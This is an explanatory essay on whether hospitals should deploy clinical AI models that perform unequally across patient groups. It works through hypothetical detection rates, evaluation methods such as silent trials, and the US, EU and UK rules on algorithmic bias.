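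In *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare*, Vandersluis and Savulescu (2024) favour a compromise that the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Priority View. On this view, benefits to people who are worse off count for more, but they don't outweigh every benefit to others. In the example, Model 2 is better than Model 1 if detecting a case in B counts more than twice as much as detecting one in A. Model 3 is not the best choice under any weighting, because it benefits nobody.

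The choice is harder if Model 2 doesn't exist. Model 1 helps both groups, so it beats present care no matter how much extra weight the hospital gives B's patients. The hospital can refuse it only if it objects to the wider gap itself or doubts that the model will do as much good as estimated.

### The case for blocking

A wider gap can harm group B directly when treatment is scarce. Suppose the hospital can treat only 1,300 patients a year, the number its doctors now detect. If it used Model 1, 1,600 patients would need those places. Filling them by lottery would give about 731 places to group A and 569 to group B, compared with the 600 patients in B who get treatment now. With Model 2, about 629 places would go to B.

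A flawed model can also harm far more people than one prejudiced doctor can. In *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, Mullainathan (2019) estimates that about 100 million people in the United States were affected by the care-management software that predicted cost instead of illness. The people for whom a model works worst may also have few other chances of a diagnosis. If doctors miss a case in A, the patient may soon see another doctor, but a patient in B may have no other doctor.

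Such patients may also lose trust in the hospital. *Toward Safe and Ethical Implementation of Health Care Artificial Intelligence* warns that biased models could compound injustice and damage relations between health systems and communities. It describes "AI exclusion cycles", in which patients cope with discrimination in ways that clinicians misread, which reinforces the discrimination. For example, a patient who expects doctors to dismiss her pain may exaggerate it, and a doctor may conclude that she only wants drugs. In the three-model example, if one in seven ill people in B stopped coming to the hospital because of Model 1, doctors would detect 70% of the remaining six-sevenths, or 60% of the whole group, which would erase B's entire gain.

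Hospitals may also find it hard to stop using a model once staff rely on it. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on models in use, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt or retire them. Even a simple formula can be hard to replace. Race-adjusted kidney equations stayed in use for two decades.

Finally, a developer that has already sold its model has less reason to improve it. Vandersluis and Savulescu, who support using some models before they work for everyone, admit that this could encourage companies to build a version for the majority and make only vague promises to everyone else.

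### What a delay costs

In the example, doctors miss 200 cases in A and 100 in B each year that they would have found with Model 1, even though the delay is supposed to protect patients in B.

A delay can still benefit group B if it forces the developer to improve the model. Suppose the developer could raise detection in B from 70% to 75% within a year, but would do so only if hospitals refused to buy the model until then. During that year, hospitals would miss 200 cases in A and 100 in B that the original model would have found. The improved model would then find 50 more cases a year in B than the original. These extra detections would offset the missed cases in B after two years of use, and those in both groups after six. If the contract obliged the developer to make the same improvement, the hospital could adopt the model at once and avoid missing those cases. The argument about incentives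 therefore supports a strict contract at least as much as it supports a refusal.

Opponents of delay also argue that a model should be compared with present care, which has disparities of its own. *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, by Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, tested eight commercial systems on 1.2 million stored eye images from London and also measured the performance of the staff who first grade such images. The staff had correctly referred 99.4% of patients under 30 with the most advanced form of diabetic retinopathy, but only 91.7% of those aged 75 or over. A rule against any disparity would therefore rule out the human graders. The systems detected between 95.8% and 99.5% of these cases overall, with largely consistent results across age, sex, ethnicity and deprivation.

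The systems differed much more in false alarms. Their false positive rates among patients with no visible disease ranged from 4.3% to 61.4%. Within a single product, the gap between patient groups ranged from 0.5 to 44 percentage points. Only eight of the 25 invited companies took part, and the others may have had worse products. A hospital could therefore learn little about the particular system it wants to buy from a general finding that AI is fair for eye screening.

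In *The Permissibility of Biased AI in a Biased World*, Muyskens, Ballantyne and colleagues (2024) discuss a real case that may resemble Model 1. An eye-screening system developed in Singapore detected 100% of Chinese patients who needed a referral, 99.3% of Indian patients and 97.1% of Malay patients. Malay people make up at least 20% of Singapore's diabetic patients but only 7.3% of those referred to specialists. If this gap exists because fewer of them come for screening, the system could reduce their share of referrals to 7.1%. Muyskens and colleagues still consider using the system permissible, because every group would gain.

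Muyskens and colleagues' argument depends on how well human graders do. They compare the system's 97% sensitivity for Malay patients with 90% for human graders, but elsewhere say that the system and the graders are about equally sensitive. If the graders already find as many Malay cases, Malay patients would gain only faster and cheaper screening. Muyskens and colleagues also consider the objection that using a biased system disrespects the group it serves worst, and reply that many accepted devices, such as pulse oximeters, are less accurate for some groups. This reply isn't very reassuring, because misleading oximeter readings can harm patients.

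There is little evidence that disadvantaged groups benefit from medical AI models. Chen, Li and Lin (2026), in *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, reviewed 171 studies of models that were approved or in use. For White and Asian patients, the models were right 82.0% of the time and clinicians 78.1%. For Black and multiracial patients, the figures were 79.7% and 79.2%, so the models had no clear advantage. In lower-middle-income countries, the models scored 5.5 points below clinicians, but the difference could be due to chance. The review's search ended in January 2024, so it doesn't cover newer models, and the team inferred patients' race from their country when studies did not report it. The results are compatible with no group being worse off, but they also suggest that a hospital shouldn't assume one group will benefit just because another does.

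### Biased models and biased people

Mullainathan, who helped investigate the care-management software, argues that bias is easier to find and correct in a model than in people. He compares that investigation with his earlier study with Marianne Bertrand of racial discrimination in hiring. They sent employers fictitious résumés with either Black-sounding or White-sounding names and waited months for replies. Résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more invitations to interview, but this average did not show which firms discriminated.

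The software was much easier to examine than people are. The researchers could see what it would do with each of hundreds of thousands of patients and compare the results by race. It was also easier to correct, because they could build a new version with a different label. Mullainathan writes that training people to overcome unconscious prejudice has had a modest effect at best.

This also answers part of the objection about scale. A mistake in widely used software affects many patients, but an update can correct it for many patients at once, whereas hospitals would have to retrain prejudiced doctors one at a time.

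Still, just because someone can measure a model's bias doesn't mean anyone will. The researchers had unusual access to the software and a cooperative manufacturer. Many American hospitals, especially independent ones, can't say that they have checked most of their models for bias. Mullainathan's own optimism depends on "proper regulation", which he said in 2019 the United States lacked. He wanted companies to preserve the data they use to build and test algorithms, and a well-funded agency with trained auditors to examine it.

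Clinicians' own bias also remains, because they usually still make the final decision. But if a hospital records the model's warnings, it can check whether clinicians ignore a larger share of the warnings about patients in B.

### A gain for every group

Goodman, Goel and Cullen propose a test in *Machine Learning, Health Disparities, and Causal Reasoning*. More people must be better off with an intervention than without it, every identifiable group must get some benefit, and benefiting one group must not mean harming another. If nobody understands why a model works, Goodman and colleagues would rely on randomised trials, as medicine does with treatments whose mechanism is unclear.

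Models 1 and 2 pass this test if detection benefits the patient. If the hospital can treat only 1,300 patients, Model 1 fails, because fewer people in B would get treatment. This is an advantage of asking whether patients are better off instead of comparing detection rates. But when treatment isn't scarce, Model 1 passes even though it doubles the gap, so the test won't satisfy people who think a wider gap is wrong in itself.

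The main objection is that nobody can verify a benefit to every identifiable group. Suppose a model helps all 20 groups in a hospital, but each is so small that it has a 10% chance of appearing worse off. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one group will appear worse off is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. Larger trials would reduce this risk, but Rudnicka and colleagues calculated that they needed about 200,000 screening visits to measure detection of the most advanced disease with similar precision in just three ethnic groups.

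A strict reading of the test would also forbid some tools that harm nobody. Vandersluis and Savulescu describe a Cambridge tool that predicts how women with breast cancer will do on different treatments. Its developers used data from almost a million women and left men out, because men's disease differs biologically and there is only about one male patient for every hundred women. Men get no benefit from the tool, but they would not be helped by withholding it from women. It seems more reasonable to demand that nobody be harmed, and to require a benefit for every group only when the developers could provide one.

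### Models that work better for disadvantaged patients

A rule about gaps should take into account which group is ahead. A fourth model that found 80% of cases in A and 92% in B would match Model 2 for A and be far better for B. A ban on wider gaps would still forbid it, because its gap is 12 points and today's is 10.

Grote and Keeling call such models "affirmative algorithms" and defend their use when clinicians' final decisions are fair. Their example is the knee-pain network, which they assume for the sake of argument is more accurate for Black patients. In their invented figures, a clinician is correct for 70% of Black patients and 90% of White patients, while the network is correct for 90% of Black patients and 70% of White patients. If the clinician and the network have equal influence, the final decisions are correct for about 80% of patients in each group.

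Letting the network diagnose Black patients and the clinician diagnose White ones would raise accuracy to 90% for both groups. But Grote and Keeling think this would be degrading for patients and would give the clinician no reason to overcome any prejudice. They would rather the clinician assess everyone and defer to the network only when the clinician is unsure and the network's confidence is high. This could also reach 90% if confidence is a good guide to reliability for both the clinician and the network. To address the clinician's bias, they suggest that the clinician also diagnose some Black patients without the network, under supervision. They warn that a clinic might still gradually adopt the first arrangement to save money.

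This defence depends on how clinicians will use the advice, which a hospital doesn't know beforehand. If they followed the network in only one out of five disagreements, their decisions would be right for 74% of Black patients and 86% of White patients. In the skin-disease experiment, the effect on the gap depended on who used the model. Grote and Keeling accept that a model's statistics can't settle this, and call for trials in clinics and studies of how staff work. Their standard is therefore more useful for deciding whether to keep a model than for deciding whether to try it.

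### Silent trials and limited use

A hospital can test a model before it affects anyone's care by running a silent trial, also called shadow mode, in which the model processes current patients' records but clinicians don't see the results. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* treats this as a stage before clinical use, when researchers must check fairness across patient groups. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a silent trial in the English health service, where the team used the results to prepare safety documents and choose the system's settings. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* notes that silent trials vary widely and have no formal guidance.

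A silent trial needs about 320 ill patients to estimate a detection rate of about 70% to within five points. Group B would have that many in about four months, during which doctors would miss about 67 cases in A and 33 in B that they might have found with Model 1. A group with only 50 ill patients a year would need more than six years. Researchers would also have to determine who was really ill, including patients whom both the doctors and the model missed, and a silent trial can't show how clinicians would respond to the model.

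A staged rollout can answer this last question. The hospital starts with a few clinics, where staff check the model's results, and adds more clinics if every patient group does at least as well as before. If the hospital chooses the order of the clinics at random, the clinics still waiting for the model provide a fair comparison.

A health system could also use a model only for the groups in which it has been validated. Vandersluis and Savulescu defend this when the model would harm other patients, as long as hospitals explain the exclusion, offer those patients better access to human care and urgently collect the missing data. Their example is DermAssist, a Google app for identifying skin conditions. Only 46 of the 16,530 samples used to train its underlying model came from people with the darkest skin type. If the app helped people with light skin but harmed those with dark skin, Vandersluis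 and Savulescu would offer it only to people with light skin for the time being.

Excluding group B from Model 1 would make sense only if the model harmed B by finding fewer than the 60% of its cases detected now. If a hospital used Model 1 only for group A, detection in B would stay at 60% instead of rising to 70%, and the gap between the groups would grow to 30 points. The hospital could also use Model 1 for A and Model 2 for B, which would find 90% of cases in A and 75% in B. Each group would then get the best model available to it, but a ban on wider gaps would still forbid this. Whether the law permits using different models for different groups is a separate question.

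*Generalization*, a paper on AI in patient care, cautions that using a model only for the patients it works well for may perpetuate past injustice if this repeatedly excludes marginalised people, especially when the groups are social rather than biological. Such selective use is also impractical when a hospital can't tell which patients to exclude. Vandersluis and Savulescu would then delay the model for everyone until it works reasonably well for under-represented groups.

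### Adoption with conditions

English hospitals are now trying a mixture of these approaches with DERM, a system that assesses photographs of possible skin cancers. It can discharge a patient from the urgent queue without a doctor looking at the photograph. The queue is long because most people in it don't have cancer. NICE, which advises the English health service on which treatments and technologies to use, reports in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) that skin specialists receive 1.2 million referrals a year. About 60% are for urgent suspected cancer, and only 6% of those urgent referrals turn out to be cancer.

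In the company's data from hospitals, DERM detected 97% of cancers. But hardly anyone in the published studies had black skin. One study included nobody with black skin, and in another only 1% of participants had black skin. The company's recent data showed no missed cancers in people with black or brown skin, but NICE's committee considered the numbers too small to rely on.

The committee's draft asked for more research first, according to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*. After complaints about the process, a review panel decided that the committee had not followed NICE's framework, which supported using DERM while evidence was gathered. NICE then allowed hospitals to use DERM for three years, on condition that the company collects the missing evidence and a health professional reviews the results of people with black or brown skin. NICE last reviewed these recommendations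 in March 2026 and left them unchanged.

The condition about skin colour is sensible. *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care*, by DERM's developer, Skin Analytics, explains that clinicians review patients with darker skin whom DERM would otherwise discharge, typically 2% to 4% of all patients. The review can find cancers that DERM missed, but it can't overrule DERM's correct warnings. Clinicians may be less accurate on dark skin, but their mistakes at this step can't lower the system's detection rate. However, the review may make more healthy people with dark skin wait for further assessment.

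Collecting enough evidence in three years will be harder. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) says that the committee can't recommend routine use without better data on black and brown skin. By NICE's figures, urgent referrals lead to about 43,000 cancer diagnoses a year, and fewer than 0.5% of skin cancers are in people from Black and Asian groups, which implies at most about 216 cases a year in these groups. If DERM assessed a tenth of them, it would see about 65 in three years. Even if it detected 62 of those, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 87% to 98%.

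NICE may withdraw its guidance if data collection falls behind or seems unlikely to fill the evidence gaps. This gives the company a reason to keep working on the problem after hospitals have bought the product, which answers part of the objection about weak incentives. But these grounds concern missing evidence and don't include a minimum detection rate for any group.

Before adopting Model 1, for instance, a hospital could agree in its contract with the developer to switch the model off if detection in B falls below the present 60%, or if it hasn't reached 75% by a set date. The hospital would also need to keep enough staff to return to the old way of working. If it checked the model after every 20 ill patients in B, a model that detects 70% would appear to fall below 60% about one time in nine by chance. Checking after every 100 would reduce this to about one time in a hundred, but the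 hospital would wait five times as long for each check, and a real fault could harm more patients in the meantime.

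## What do laws and regulators require when a model performs unequally?

None of the main American, European or British rules on clinical models sets a maximum performance gap between groups, so a hospital whose model detects 90% of cases in one group and 70% in another has no numerical legal limit to check that gap against. The rules differ on who must look for gaps, who must act on them, and whether an unintended gap counts as discrimination. American federal rules loosened in 2026, first on unintended racial gaps and then on what software companies must disclose.

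### The duty on American hospitals

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 American health insurance law, forbids discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. That includes nearly every hospital. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) added a rule on "patient care decision support tools", which covers anything a hospital uses to support clinical decisions, from a neural network to a paper flowchart. The National Health Law Program's *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms* points out that many other tools used in health care fall outside this definition.

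The official text, in eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities*, contains a ban and two duties. Since July 5, 2024, a hospital must not discriminate through its use of these tools. Since May 1, 2025, it must also

- make reasonable efforts to identify the tools it uses whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability;
- make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from using each of those tools.

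These two duties depend on a tool's inputs, not its results, so a model that used none of the six characteristics would fall outside them, however many cases it missed in one group. Few models are entirely uncovered, because age is such a common input. Once a model uses age, the duty to reduce risk, read literally, covers any discrimination that results from using the tool, not just age discrimination, though HHS could read it more narrowly. HHS's own examples don't quite fit the text, since one of them, the pulse oximeter, has no setting for race.

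The department's Office for Civil Rights, which enforces the rule, explained "reasonable efforts" in a letter to hospitals and insurers, *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025). To identify risky tools, a hospital might read published research, keep a register of its models, or ask vendors which variables their models use. If a vendor won't answer, the hospital's technical staff could test whether a model's output changes when they change the patient's recorded race or sex. This test reveals whether the model uses race, but the hospital would have to compare the model's results with patients' actual outcomes to learn whether it misses more cases in one racial group.

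A hospital might reduce the risk by letting staff override the tool, auditing its results in real use, or telling patients about it, but none of these steps is compulsory. The office judges each hospital separately and expects more from a large one with a technical department and a health equity officer than from a small practice. It also considers what information was available and whether the hospital used the tool as its developer intended. It scrutinizes race as an input more closely than age, which more often has a clinical justification.

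The letter applies this to the race-adjusted kidney equation. A hospital that kept the equation would have to make reasonable efforts to ensure that patients recorded as Black got the same referrals and transplant places they would have got if recorded as non-Black. It could also switch to the newer equation. The rule therefore requires a hospital to try to fix the problem, but not to succeed or to stop using the tool. If HHS finds actual discrimination, it can order remedial action, and its enforcement powers include ending federal funding. A hospital can't pass this responsibility to the developer, because its liability is separate, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Section 1557 Patient Care Decision Support Tools*.

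The letter is dated January 10, 2025, ten days before the new president took office. As the May deadline approached, the American College of Radiology reported that several online compliance resources had disappeared and that the department's enforcement plans had become less clear.

The section on decision tools has survived so far. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 regulation that extended sex discrimination to gender identity, but not this section. HHS confirmed in a June notice in the Federal Register (2026) that everything else remains in force. The regulation may change again. The Center for Reproductive Rights' *Trump Administration Releases the Long Overdue 2026 Unified Agenda* reports that a new section 1557 proposal is on the government's list of planned rules. HHS had not yet published the text, but the group expected it to concern sex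 discrimination.

### When nobody intended the gap

In law, a practice has a disparate impact if it applies to everyone but harms one group more, whether or not anyone intended it to. Most disparities in clinical models are of this kind. For example, a model trained to predict health-care costs as a stand-in for medical need can direct less help to Black patients even if nobody wanted that.

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. Until July 2026, HHS's Title VI regulations also prohibited methods that had a discriminatory effect. This mattered for clinical models because the section 1557 regulation's specific prohibitions on race discrimination come from those regulations.

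A 2025 presidential order made it federal policy to end disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The Department of Justice (2025) amended its own Title VI regulations that December, and HHS followed in July 2026 with a rule that took effect immediately and without public comment. In its announcement, HHS argued that the old provisions encouraged "racial balancing" and went beyond the statute, which in its view prohibits only intentional discrimination. HHS will still consider statistical disparities, along with other evidence, when it investigates whether discrimination was intentional.

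HHS's removal of disparate impact provisions from its Title VI regulations changes little for individual patients in court, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that they could not sue over disparate impact under Title VI. That ruling left enforcement to the agencies. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* concludes that people harmed by disparate impact now have effectively no remedy under Title VI. It also notes that the change is limited to that law, so HHS did not alter the rules on sex, age and disability.

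The rule on decision tools still requires hospitals to reduce "the risk of discrimination", but it is unclear whether this still covers an unintended racial gap. HHS would probably say it doesn't. Under that reading, a hospital that knew its model missed more Black patients and kept using it would break the rule only if other evidence pointed to intent.

The change may also make some corrections legally riskier. One of the provisions HHS removed allowed hospitals to give special consideration to race to reach groups that a programme had served badly. Setting a lower threshold for Black patients, one of the simplest corrections, deliberately treats patients differently by race, while training the model on a better label or lowering the threshold for everyone does not. Hospitals therefore have legal as well as practical reasons to prefer corrections at the source.

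### What the vendor has to disclose

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, certifies the software in which American hospitals keep patient records. Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool has had to show users 31 facts about it, a list known in the industry as a model card. The facts include who built and funded the tool, the intended patients, the training data, known risks, and how well it performs, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Developers also had to manage the tool's risks. Because the rule was a disclosure rule, a hospital could buy a model with a large performance gap between patient groups as long as the card was complete.

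The model card requirement is about to end. In December 2025, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* proposed removing 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and, separately, the whole model card. The proposal would also have ended the duty to manage risk, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reports that ONC then dropped much of the plan. The final rule of October 2026 removes only 14 criteria but still abolishes the model card. According to Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, the rule as a whole will save $1.55 billion in compliance costs.

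The final version of ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) was due for publication on October 28. It takes effect 60 days after publication, on December 27, with some parts following on January 1, 2027. In early December 2026, the model card therefore remains a legal requirement for a few more weeks.

Losing the card also affects section 1557. A hospital without it will find it harder to identify a risky tool, but will also have a better excuse for failing to, since the Office for Civil Rights considers what the developer told the hospital. Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts. Large systems probably have the bargaining power to get it, but independent hospitals, which are already the least likely to check their models for bias, may not.

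The FDA reviews software that counts as a medical device, such as the automated eye exam. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that companies test performance in subgroups, for example by age, sex and race, and describe the results to users. FDA guidance isn't binding, and this draft sets no maximum performance gap between subgroups for AI devices in general. Congress has also exempted some decision-support software from device regulation if clinicians can check the basis for its recommendations, so the FDA doesn't review some of the tools that hospitals use.

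### Europe puts the duty on the maker

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates the company that makes a model more heavily than the hospital that uses it. A medical model is high-risk under the Act if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it, as it does for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. Article 10 requires the maker of a high-risk system to

- use data that are relevant and sufficiently representative of the people on whom it is meant to be used;
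- examine the data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination;
- take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases.

Under Article 13, the instructions must also give the system's performance for specific groups where appropriate. The developer of a model that performs unequally therefore needs to examine, correct and disclose the problem, but any gap that remains doesn't automatically keep the model off the market.

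A company can't measure a racial gap without knowing patients' race, and EU data protection law tightly restricts the use of such information. The AI Act makes an exception for finding and correcting bias in high-risk systems. The company may use sensitive data only if this is strictly necessary and other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not work. It must limit access to the data, must not pass it on, and must delete it once the bias is corrected. The exception doesn't help if race was never recorded, as in France's national health databases.

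These duties do not yet bind medical device makers. The Act as adopted applies them from August 2, 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as August 2, 2028. The same proposal would let companies and users of other AI systems also process sensitive data to correct bias.

### Britain and California

British law applies an effects test like the one HHS has dropped for race. The Equality Act 2010 prohibits a practice that applies to everyone but puts one racial group or one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. A hospital might defend an unequal model by arguing that the model finds more cases in every group than doctors did and that no fairer model was available.

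Public bodies, including National Health Service hospitals, must also consider equality when they make decisions. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by using facial-recognition software without trying to find out whether it was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data secret, but the court held that this did not relieve the police of the duty. By the same reasoning, a vendor's refusal to share results for each group would not excuse a British hospital.

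California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, regulates how insurers use software to decide whether a treatment is medically necessary. The software must not discriminate, directly or indirectly, in violation of state or federal law, and only a licensed clinician may refuse treatment on medical grounds. An insurer can still use an unequal model to sort requests, so how much the law protects patients depends on how often clinicians disagree with the software.

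### One hospital under two laws

Suppose a hospital audits a model that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays. The model finds 85% of cases in White patients and 75% in Black patients. It uses the patient's age but not race.

| | Section 1557 in the United States | EU AI Act, once its duties apply to devices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who had to look for the gap beforehand? | Nobody had to measure it. The hospital had to identify the model as one that uses age. | The maker had to examine its data for bias. |
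| Must the hospital report the gap? | No | Yes, to the maker and the authorities, if it has reason to think the model presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights |
| Must it stop using the model? | No | Yes, it must suspend use under the same condition |
| Who must repair the model? | The hospital must make reasonable efforts to reduce any risk of discrimination. | The maker must correct or withdraw it if it doesn't comply with the Act. |

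The rules in the European column are stricter, but much depends on what counts as a risk. EU product law defines a risk as a danger beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose, and people could argue about whether a ten-point gap meets that definition. If the maker had used representative data, tried to reduce the gap and stated it in the instructions, the model might comply with the Act without further changes. The hospital would then know about the gap but have no right to a better model.

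The American hospital has more freedom in how it responds, but less help. It could lower the threshold for everyone or have a radiologist reread the images the model had cleared. Either step would probably count as a reasonable effort, even if most of the gap remained. If the hospital did nothing, HHS could act on the racial gap only with evidence of intent to discriminate. The July change did not affect the rules that cover a gap between men and women.

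### Which side of the debate each law takes

The EU comes closest to the position of National Nurses United, which wants developers to carry the burden of proof, because it makes companies deal with bias before they sell a model. The union would still object that a model with a documented performance gap can reach patients. Section 1557 is closer to the view of Gajane and colleagues that fairness problems are a reason to correct a model, not to reject it. But the rule accepts reasonable effort, so it doesn't guarantee that the problems will be corrected.

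British law is close to the American expert panel's view that organisations can prevent bias and should answer for unfair results. HHS's new reading of Title VI is closer to fairness through unawareness, because a violation depends on whether a hospital deliberately treated patients differently by race, not on whether they fared equally well. Once the model card requirement is gone, American policy will leave hospitals and vendors to settle disclosure in their contracts, which suits hospitals that know what to ask for.
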